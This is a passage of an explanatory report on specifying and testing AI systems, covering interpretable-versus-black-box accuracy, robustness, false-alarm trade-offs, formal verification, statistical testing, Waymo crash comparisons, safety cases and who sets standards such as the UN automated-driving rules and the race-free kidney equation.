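Rudin's claim that simple models do about as well as black boxes relied partly on a comparison in which a short list of rules tied with COMPAS. Newer comparisons cover many more datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) tests models on seven datasets of facts that fit in a table, such as age or number of arrests. It scores them by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that averages performance over all categories, including rare ones. XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many decision trees, generally did best.

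| Model | Points behind XGBoost (out of 100), best case | Points behind, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.5 | 61.6 |
| Single decision tree | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| XNNTab | Ahead by 0.2 | 6.4 |

XNNTab was within two points of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. The gap can therefore be small or very large, depending on the data and which interpretable model the developer tries. XNNTab is a neural network designed to be readable. A data scientist may find it interpretable, but a defence lawyer couldn't work out its output by hand, as she could with a table of five facts.

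Additive models are easy to read because they calculate a separate contribution for each fact and add them up. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that they stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many facts. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for patients who are old, have kidney disease and take a second drug. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each of these facts can't represent that pattern properly.

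*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. The extra time matters little for a court tool that a developer retrains once a year.

On tabular data, recent work has narrowed the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that a readable version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted about as well as its black-box counterpart. But black-box models are improving too. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines a new kind of model, trained in advance to handle many different tables, and describes it as accurate but opaque. If the choice of an interpretable model rests on an old comparison, that comparison is worth repeating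 against these newer models.

The evidence is less clear for images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that shares Rudin's position, argues that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. Success on a benchmark doesn't show that such a model would match the best black box on a particular hospital's X-rays, and the tabular results from 2025 and 2026 are no evidence either way. To find out, the hospital would have to train both kinds of model and compare them on its own scans.

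### Accuracy and robustness

A robust model keeps working when its inputs change, whether by accident or because somebody is trying to fool it. Robustness can conflict with accuracy because some patterns that help a model predict are easily disrupted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model classifies skin lesions by fine texture and is right for 95% of ordinary photographs, while another uses shape and is right for 85%. An attacker can add noise that makes the first model wrong every time but doesn't affect the second. The texture model is then more accurate overall only if fewer than about 10.5% of the photographs have been altered.

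When inputs change by accident, accuracy and robustness often only seem to conflict. Removing the hospital markers that helped the pneumonia models would lower their scores on scans from the same hospitals, but those scores overstated how well the models could read lungs. The same change might raise their scores at new hospitals. Deliberate attacks are harder to plan for, because the share of altered images depends on what an attacker stands to gain. A specification should name the changes a model must withstand and set a minimum accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs.

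Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, argue that models that rely on causes of the outcome rather than correlations will lose less accuracy when conditions change. This is plausible for changes between hospitals or cities. Their position paper gives a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy driving and diagnostic models now lose when they are made robust.

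### Caution and usefulness

A cautious system can become too annoying or obstructive to use. Suppose a car decides ten times a second whether to brake for a pedestrian, and wrongly brakes once in 100,000 decisions. The car would stop needlessly about every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make 3,600 needless stops daily. Some would block a narrow street or hold up an ambulance, and others would cause rear-end collisions.

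The developer could have the car wait a second to confirm each detection, as Uber did. This would make the ride smoother, but at 50 km/h the car would travel another 14 metres in that second, putting pedestrians at greater risk. A smooth ride and pedestrian safety conflict if the detector is fixed and the car can only brake hard or not at all. Braking gently when the detector's confidence is low reduces this conflict, because a false alarm then slows the car slightly instead of stopping it.

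The 2026 simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues give some evidence that retraining a detector can reduce the conflict, but simulating a few scenarios can't show how often a fleet would block roads.

In medicine, too much caution can make a model less safe. Suppose a sensitive sepsis model catches 90% of cases but sounds so many alerts that nurses respond to only half of them. Nurses then act on 45% of cases. If a stricter model catches 70% of cases and nurses respond to 80% of its alerts, they act on 56%. (These numbers are invented too, and the results hold only if nurses ignore correct and false alerts equally often.) A hospital that compared only the models' sensitivities would choose the worse one. It should measure how often nurses respond before it lowers a model's alert threshold.

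Recent work has reduced this trade-off. At the same sensitivity, Epic's second sepsis model raised roughly half as many false alarms per correctly flagged patient as the first, and the Swedish screening trial found more cancers at the same specificity. In both cases hospitals improved one property without worsening the other, though they still have to choose a threshold.

### Recording the choice

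Whoever has the authority to choose should write down what they gave up. For the hospital with three models, a short record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option chosen | Y |
| Options rejected | X, because its sensitivity in the smaller group is only 80%. Z, because Y is better for both groups. |
| Rule | At least 85% sensitivity in each group, then the highest overall sensitivity |
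| Weight this implies | Missing one patient in the smaller group is at least as bad as missing four in the larger group |
| Who bears the cost | Compared with X, 40 more missed patients in the larger group per 1,000 sick patients, and 10 fewer in the smaller group |
| What would reopen the choice | A new model, or test results that put Y below 85% in either group |

A floor or a ranking doesn't state any weights, but choosing Y over X still implies one. Writing it down lets other people object to it. The hospital might decide that a weight of four to one is too high, or find that nobody had thought about it. The record should give each group's results separately, because Z would look best if it gave only the gap between groups.

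The people harmed by a choice between properties are often not the ones who made it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of mortgage applications, in which a fairness constraint raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and approvals for everyone else by 6%. Wrong approvals rose by 362%, measured against past lending decisions that were themselves biased. If some of those borrowers can't repay, the lender that adopted the constraint loses money. When a court adopts a similar constraint, any extra crime harms victims who had no part in the decision, and any extra detention harms defendants who would have gone free under another rule.

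## Testing whether a system meets its specification

A hospital that requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group must also decide what test result would count as a failure. Suppose a model flags 174 of 200 sick patients from one group, or 87%. A model with a true sensitivity of 84% could easily do that well by luck. If the hospital rejects a model only on strong evidence that it falls short, this one passes, because it would fail only if it flagged about 160 patients or fewer. If the hospital accepts a model only on strong evidence that it meets the requirement, this one fails, because it would need to flag about 180. A testable requirement therefore includes the number of cases, their source, and whether the developer must show that the model is good enough or a critic must show that it isn't.

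### Proof

Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a model has a property for every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the set often consists of all slightly altered versions of one photograph, such as those with each pixel up to 1% lighter or darker. The verifier proves that the label is the same for every version, finds a version with a different label, or stops without an answer.

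In a toy example, let x be the change in a photograph's brightness, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The model has two internal units. The "bright" unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The "dark" unit outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The pedestrian score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, and it must stay above zero.

1. The verifier works out a range for each unit. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2 and the score is at least −0.5. This isn't enough to prove the property.
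2. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the dark unit outputs zero, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the bright unit outputs zero, and the score is again at least 0.5.
3. The score is above zero in both cases, so the property holds for every x, including all the values nobody tried.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoided checking enough of these cases separately to handle networks of that size built to help aircraft avoid collisions. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they mostly checked the effects of very small changes to single images. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), verification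 still scales badly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that some newer vehicles and robots use.

For cars, defining the inputs is at least as hard as handling the size of the model. The aircraft networks take five numbers, such as distances and speeds, so engineers can define a set like "every aircraft that is far away and slow", but nobody can define the set of all photographs that contain a pedestrian. A developer might prove that small pixel changes don't affect the labels of 1,000 photographs, but that proof doesn't cover the next photograph, or the same street in fog.

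A court can prove much more about a simple score. Rudin's table of points for predicting arrest sorts people by three ranges of prior arrests, three ranges of age, and whether they have a prior arrest under a local ordinance. A tester can check all 18 combinations by hand to prove that more prior arrests never lower the predicted risk.

### Verifying a whole vehicle

A proof about a model is useful only if it supports a requirement on the whole system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into components, gathers the most suitable evidence for each, and combines the results. One example is a simplified emergency braking system that has to keep its distance from the car in front. It estimates the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median.

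Vin and colleagues assume the manufacturers guarantee the radar when the car in front is wide enough and the laser when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser estimates are both within a metre of the true distance, so is the median of all three, whatever the camera's estimate. The researchers could therefore prove that the measured distance was accurate whenever both guarantees applied, which was 35% of the situations they modelled. They also proved that the controller brakes when the measured distance is too short. With both proofs, they could use all their simulation time on the other 65%.

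With the system divided into components, eight hours of simulation guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Simulating the whole system for the same time guaranteed only 91.55%, which the divided approach had exceeded after 15 minutes. Dividing the system also means that when someone retrains one component, the evidence for the others remains valid.

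A guarantee of 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in about one case in 18, which is far too often for a real road. The guarantee also depends on the assumed sensor guarantees, and the example simulates the camera with a formula that adds random error to the true distance. The study shows that this approach can save testing time, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet verify a real car.

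Engineers can also verify a simpler backup controller instead of the learned model. Zheng and colleagues recommend a monitor that switches from the learned controller to the verified one when it detects danger. The proof covers what the backup does, but the car still depends on the monitor detecting danger in time.

### Tests that need no right answer

Nobody knows the correct risk score for a particular defendant, so a tester can't check a model's output against it. The tester may still know how two outputs should compare. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's credit model. If the model refuses someone a loan and their income then falls, it should still refuse. This is a 2-safety property because two runs of the model are enough to show a violation. For a k-safety property, k runs are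 enough.

Christakis and colleagues trained a neural network and a decision tree on ProPublica's COMPAS data and tested each for 12 such properties. One test worked like this:

1. Pick a random defendant from the test data.
2. Make a copy of the record with between one and ten more felonies, and start again if the total exceeds 20.
3. Run the model on both records.
4. Record a violation if the copy gets a lower risk category.

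The researchers ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. The neural network violated seven of the 12 properties and the decision tree six, although the models were 74% and 72% accurate. Both were the researchers' own models, not COMPAS itself. The study also covered credit applications, images, speech, hotel reviews and a moon-landing game. In total, the tests found violations of 24 of the 30 properties.

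Passing these tests can mean very little. Four of the six properties that held did so only because the models almost never used the relevant facts. A model that gave every defendant the same score would pass all 12 COMPAS tests, so a specification must also require accuracy.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one, and developers can use the violations to improve a model. In the moon-landing game, the researchers expanded the training to include situations that had exposed violations. In eight of ten runs, the version with the fewest violations had fewer than its ordinarily trained counterpart, and the highest score improved in nine. A hospital could run similar tests on scans, such as checking whether a model that finds a tumour in a blurred image also finds it in the sharp original. Christakis and colleagues tested this property on handwritten digits, and their model violated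 it.

### Training under a statistical constraint

A developer can also build a test into the training procedure. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software for this, which they named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes a constraint, such as a gap of at most 15 percentage points between the shares of men and women who get a loan. The user also sets the largest acceptable chance that the finished model will violate the constraint. The software then takes four steps:

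1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model on one part, aiming for both good performance and compliance.
3. It tests the candidate on the other part and calculates how bad the true result could plausibly be.
4. If the candidate would meet the constraint even then, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a court wants a false positive rate of at most 20% and accepts a 5% chance of error. One way to do the third step is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed rate:

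margin = √(ln 20 / 2n)

Here n is the number of people in the test data who did not reoffend. With 1,000 such people, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the candidate passes only if its observed rate is 16.1% or lower. With 100, the margin is 12.2 points and the observed rate must be 7.8% or lower, so a small county might get no model.

In a demonstration with made-up house prices, the software needed about 1,000 records before it returned any model. Its models were less accurate than those from ordinary regression, but they never broke the fairness constraint, while ordinary regression always did.

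The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test data. Researchers have developed separate Seldonian algorithms for use when the populations differ. The guarantee also assumes that the developer does not keep trying new models until one passes. If 20 unacceptable models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The usefulness of a constraint on false positives also depends on the quality of the court's arrest records.

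### The rule of three

Requirements about deaths or other rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose a system runs n times without a failure, and let p be its chance of failing each time. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

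n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes all of 5,000 random tests of a k-safety property, for example, the rate of violations among such cases is probably below 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive

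3 ÷ (1.09/100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. This helps explain why Britain declined to set a numerical target that small trials would have to meet.

Even a very safe fleet could fail such a test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% at half the human death rate and 74% at a tenth of the human rate. If one death occurs, the fleet has to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

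The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update or a move to a new city can change that rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar calculation in ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of driving functions. It reviews ways to reduce the amount of driving required and concludes that some are promising but none can fully replace road tests.

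One way to get more crashes to study is to simulate traffic that is more dangerous than real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as part of an independent driving test. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once in 10,000 miles of real traffic and once in ten miles of simulation. If each crash that follows a simulated cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash, the estimated rate is still correct for ordinary traffic, and the test needs far fewer miles.

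*TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to estimate that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashes about four times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave the program perfect information about surrounding objects, so perception errors can't explain the high rate. Some of the crashes may have happened because the simulated drivers behaved unlike real ones. A very low crash rate in a simulator could be wrong for the same reason.

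### How many patients a fairness test needs

A requirement that a model work equally well in two groups also takes a lot of data to test. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 85% in the other. For a test that uses the usual 5% significance level and has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of sick patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

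Only patients with the disease count towards a test of sensitivity. If 10% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 6,800 patients in each group to include 680 with the disease. In the Swedish mammography trial, roughly seven women in 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or soon afterwards. At that rate, finding 680 cancers in each group would take about 100,000 women per group, nearly as many as in the whole trial.

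Detecting a smaller gap, such as 90% versus 88%, takes about 3,800 sick patients in each group. A report of "no significant difference" based on 50 patients per group is therefore very weak evidence of equal treatment.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its human benchmarks come from police crash reports and state mileage figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports reductions of 85% for suspected serious injuries, 92% for pedestrian crashes and 96% for crashes at intersections.

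Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026 on its website, covering 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

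One objection to these results is that Waymo's own researchers produced them. The researchers used federally required crash reports and published enough detail for others to check the classification. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, then carried out its own study, though the mileage figures still came from Waymo. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot considers the study's independence important because earlier reports came from Waymo.

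Human and driverless crashes are also hard to count in the same way. Companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't call the police after a crash. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported incidents would have reached the police if a human had been driving. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference.

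The IIHS results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure.

The benchmark is an average driver, which Streetsblog USA called far too low a bar in a headline. Careful and competent drivers would do better than average, but to match Waymo's injury figures they would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Without separate crash figures for careful and competent drivers, nobody can check whether they do.

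There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities it serves, but the cars haven't driven far enough to show the same for deaths. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes one death, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell, and was struck by another car. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

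These results don't apply to other companies' cars. Most companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method can't show whether its cars are safe.

### The safety case

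No single test covers everything a car must do, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that the draft UN regulation on automated driving also requires. An invented extract for a driverless taxi might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup controller brakes when the measured gap is too short | A formal proof | The measurement is wrong |
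| The car detects children within braking distance | Tests by age, distance and lighting | All the tests took place in dry weather |
| The fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Crash counts and mileage | A major software update since then |
| The company will correct new hazards | Monitoring records and staff procedures | Nobody has the authority to stop the fleet |

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, want the argument to cover both the vehicle and the organisation that builds it, throughout the vehicle's working life. They also want it to explain why anyone should trust the evidence, for example by describing independent reviews and attempts to find counterarguments. They note that companies' public safety reports often leave the argument implicit. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, published the structure of its argument but not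 the evidence for its claims.

A safety case makes it easier to see which assumption a claim depends on, but a well-organised argument can still be wrong. The last column of the table is useful only if someone knowledgeable and independent enough tries to fill it in.

### Monitoring after release

Evidence from before release can become outdated because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the cases it is used on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or police may start patrolling a different district. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan for monitoring vehicles in use, which can include checking whether the risk estimated at release was accurate.

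Some warning signs appear before anyone knows the outcomes. If a model normally flags 170 of every 1,000 patients, chance will rarely move that number by more than about 25. A clinic that sees 260 flags per 1,000 patients should investigate, though the count won't show whether the cause is a faulty camera or an outbreak of disease. If the model began to overlook more sick patients and flag more healthy ones, the total might stay the same and the clinic could miss a serious problem.

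Checking outcomes is more reliable but slower. A hospital needs about 250 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. At ten cases a month, that takes about two years. The hospital must also find the patients the model missed, for example by giving a random sample of unflagged patients a second test.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it, so a plan should state in advance what would make the operator restrict or stop the system. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. *Data* found no record of a Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix. If Waymo had waited for a statistically significant number of crashes, it would have acted much later.

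### How a passed test can mislead

Developers who know how a regulator will measure their system can raise its score without improving the system. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for cases where optimizing a system too heavily for a specified metric makes it worse at the underlying requirement or at its main task. Suppose a regulator tests cars with a standard child-sized dummy. A manufacturer could train its detector on thousands of pictures of the dummy until the car brakes for it every time, without improving the detection of real children.

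A developer can do something similar unintentionally by choosing the model with the best test result. Suppose 100 models all have a true sensitivity of 85%, and the developer tests each on 200 sick patients. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best one will probably score about 91% by luck alone. The developer can detect this inflated score by testing the chosen model on patients who weren't used to choose it.

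Luz de Araujo and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that measure some extra requirement, such as fairness or robustness. Researchers tried to improve the metric in 62 of these papers and studied how doing so affected other metrics in 48. But 59 papers gave no advice on how developers should use the metric when building a system. Reporting several measures, including some that the developer didn't optimise, makes overfitting easier to detect.

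Tests can also mislead when the developer chooses the scenarios. If a car passes 1,000 scenarios that its manufacturer selected, the rule of three doesn't show that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of real situations, because the manufacturer didn't draw them at random from real traffic. Adding only rare and dramatic situations won't make the test representative. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their proposed driving test therefore includes ordinary manoeuvres at several levels of risk, as well as unscripted simulated traffic. An independent tester can also keep the exact scenarios secret and change them between tests.

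Sometimes a result is correct but concerns the wrong property. A proof that small pixel changes don't affect a detector is no evidence that it works in fog. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, to match the way police count vehicles. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two vehicles behind it collided while avoiding it, the comparison would not count that crash against Waymo.

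## Who decides which specification counts

Tests can show whether a car drives as well as a careful and competent driver, but not whether that is the right standard. Someone has to choose the standard, just as someone has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each additional sick patient found, and the score at which a court recommends jail. These choices often fall to committees that few of the affected people have heard of.

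### The UN vote on automated driving

A working group drafted the UN rules on automated driving. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), its four secretaries came from two associations of carmakers, a Japanese vehicle standards body and the engineering society SAE International. The group held 35 meetings in two years.

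Outsiders had some chances to influence the draft. The US Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comments on it. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures asked the drafters to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a July meeting, after the vote.

Governments voted on 24 June 2026. They held two votes on the same technical requirements, because two international agreements with different members cover vehicle rules:

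| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Votes needed | A qualified majority of those voting | Consensus |
| Countries that recognise each other's approvals | Yes | No |
| United States, China and Canada | Not members | Voted in favour |
| Status in October 2026 | Open to objections | Established on 24 June |

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the vote, and all voted yes, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The Regulation isn't in force yet because the six months for objections began only on 30 July, when the United Nations notified the parties. Objections from more than a fifth of them (at least 13) would stop it. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected wait as "roughly one month" from June,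 which was wrong for the Regulation. The earliest realistic date for it to take effect is the end of January 2027.

The EU's governments settle a joint position before such votes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists the driving rules with many others, including rules on moped tyres and child seats. The Commission recommended voting for all of them, citing safety policy, trade and the competitiveness of European carmakers, but didn't discuss whether a competent and careful driver was the right benchmark.

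The vote also left much of the choice for later. Each manufacturer will propose what careful driving means for its own cars and defend that definition in a safety case. One country's approval authority then accepts or rejects the case, and the other parties to the 1958 agreement recognise its approval. People in Rome may therefore share the road with a car whose safety case only Dutch officials have examined. A new workshop on how to apply the rules is due to meet in October 2026. The candidates for co-secretary are the carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents testing and inspection companies (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

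### Britain's longer route to the same standard

Britain debated the question in public for several years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, offered three possible standards, as the Department for Transport recounts:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

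All respondents agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Law Commissions therefore recommended that a minister set the standard. The government of the time proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that cars could meet this one.

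Those percentages describe the people who chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants. The department later commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants could discuss the standard before judging it. They gave it moderate support, and supported it more once they understood that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one. They also found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

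The department chose "equivalent to" partly to match the UN rules, although the Automated Vehicles Act also allows a higher standard. Britain voted for those rules in Geneva one week after the department opened its final consultation. The UN Regulation may be in force by the time both Houses of Parliament vote on the British principles. Parliament could still insist on a higher standard, because the Regulation sets only a minimum, but it would be asking ministers to go beyond a text they helped to write. The public debate has probably influenced how the government explains the standard more than how high the standard is.

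### The kidney equation

In medicine, a professional society can change a specification without a legislative vote. To estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, US doctors put the patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, into an equation that researchers fitted to patient data. The 2009 version also used age, sex and race. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same filtration rate.

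A higher result means healthier kidneys. American patients who aren't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their result falls to 20 or below, so the multiplier could make Black patients start later. In 2020, after medical students and others had campaigned against the multiplier, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that included doctors, researchers and kidney patients.

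Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2021) describe the task force's method in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*. The members identified 26 ways to estimate kidney function, narrowed them to five, and compared those on six criteria:

- whether laboratories could run the necessary tests in a standard way
- how easily hospitals could adopt the approach
- how diverse the patients behind the equation were
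- how closely its results matched directly measured filtration
- what it would do to patients' care and outcomes
- how well it centred on patients

They recommended a new equation, fitted again without race. For a man of 50, the two equations give these results:

| | Creatinine 3.5 mg/dl | Creatinine 3.6 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, Black | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| 2009 equation, not Black | 19.2 | 18.6 |
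| 2021 equation, everyone | 20.4 | 19.7 |

The change lets a Black man with a creatinine level of 3.6 start building up waiting time and stops a white man with a level of 3.5 from doing so.

The new equation is less accurate than the old one for some patients. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared both with measured filtration. The old equation's typical error was 3.7 units too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for others. The new one's was 3.6 too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others, so the difference between the groups grew from 3.2 units to 7.5. The old equation would have come closer to meeting a specification that required equal errors, but a specification that prohibited the use of race would have ruled it out.

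The task force had defensible reasons. Race is a crude stand-in for whatever raises creatinine, and underestimating kidney function makes late treatment less likely. The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, because an equation that uses both markers is more accurate, with a smaller difference between groups. Still, it could not determine by measurement how much accuracy to give up to avoid sorting patients by race.

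The two societies had no legal power over laboratories. But in 2022 the national organ transplant network prohibited race-based estimates for transplant candidates, and in January 2023 it told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received corrections averaging two years. Because there are too few kidneys, moving these patients up the waiting list moved others down. The corrections may well have been fair, but they don't show how the new equation has affected survival, which will take longer to measure.

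### Who turns a risk score into a recommendation

Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rely on a local table, often called a matrix, to turn its ratings into a recommendation. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, advises counties to form a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to design the matrix. Two counties can therefore give different recommendations for the same person with the same ratings.

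Suppose a team has these figures for the three highest ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | Defendants | Would be arrested again if released |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 60 |
| 5 | 120 | 48 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 |

If the matrix recommends detention from a rating of five, it covers 180 people. Lowering the threshold to four adds 200 people and prevents up to 60 more arrests. The other 140 would not have been arrested, so a team that chooses four accepts more than two needless detentions for each arrest it prevents. Choosing the threshold is a political judgement, although it may look like a technical setting.

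Officials can also change a matrix without changing the score. In 2017, New Jersey's courts revised theirs to recommend against release for more people charged with gun offences.

COMPAS leaves less of this work to the county. Its developer divides the scores of a reference population into ten equal groups and labels the top three "high risk", so the label means that a person scores roughly in the top 30% of that population. If everyone in the population became half as likely to reoffend, 30% of them would still be labelled high risk. A judge who reads the label as a measure of how dangerous someone is has in effect let the developer choose the threshold.

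A local team is better placed than a vendor to make this choice, because its members answer to the county and know what alternatives to jail it offers. But the team may not include anyone who has been in jail, and its officials may lean toward detention, since a murder by a released defendant is much more likely to make the news than a needless jailing.

Legislators can set the rule themselves but still leave judges to decide who benefits from it. In 2011 Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom its risk tool rated low or moderate, though judges could override the default by giving a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode it more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

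### European standards for "appropriate" accuracy

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define that level. The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical specifications in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. Their joint committee has worked on AI since 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't take part in the drafting.

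Companies don't have to follow these standards. But if the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the company has broken the law must then prove it. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that proving compliance in any other way is so costly that companies have little real choice but to follow the standards.

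The work has gone slowly. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a newsletter that Europe's trade union confederation helps to produce, gives the position in February 2026:

| Draft standard | Position |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Failed to get enough support in its public enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments |
| Risk management | With the Commission for review before the enquiry |
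| Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission for review before the enquiry |
| Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| Bias | Still under revision |
| Data quality | Still under revision |

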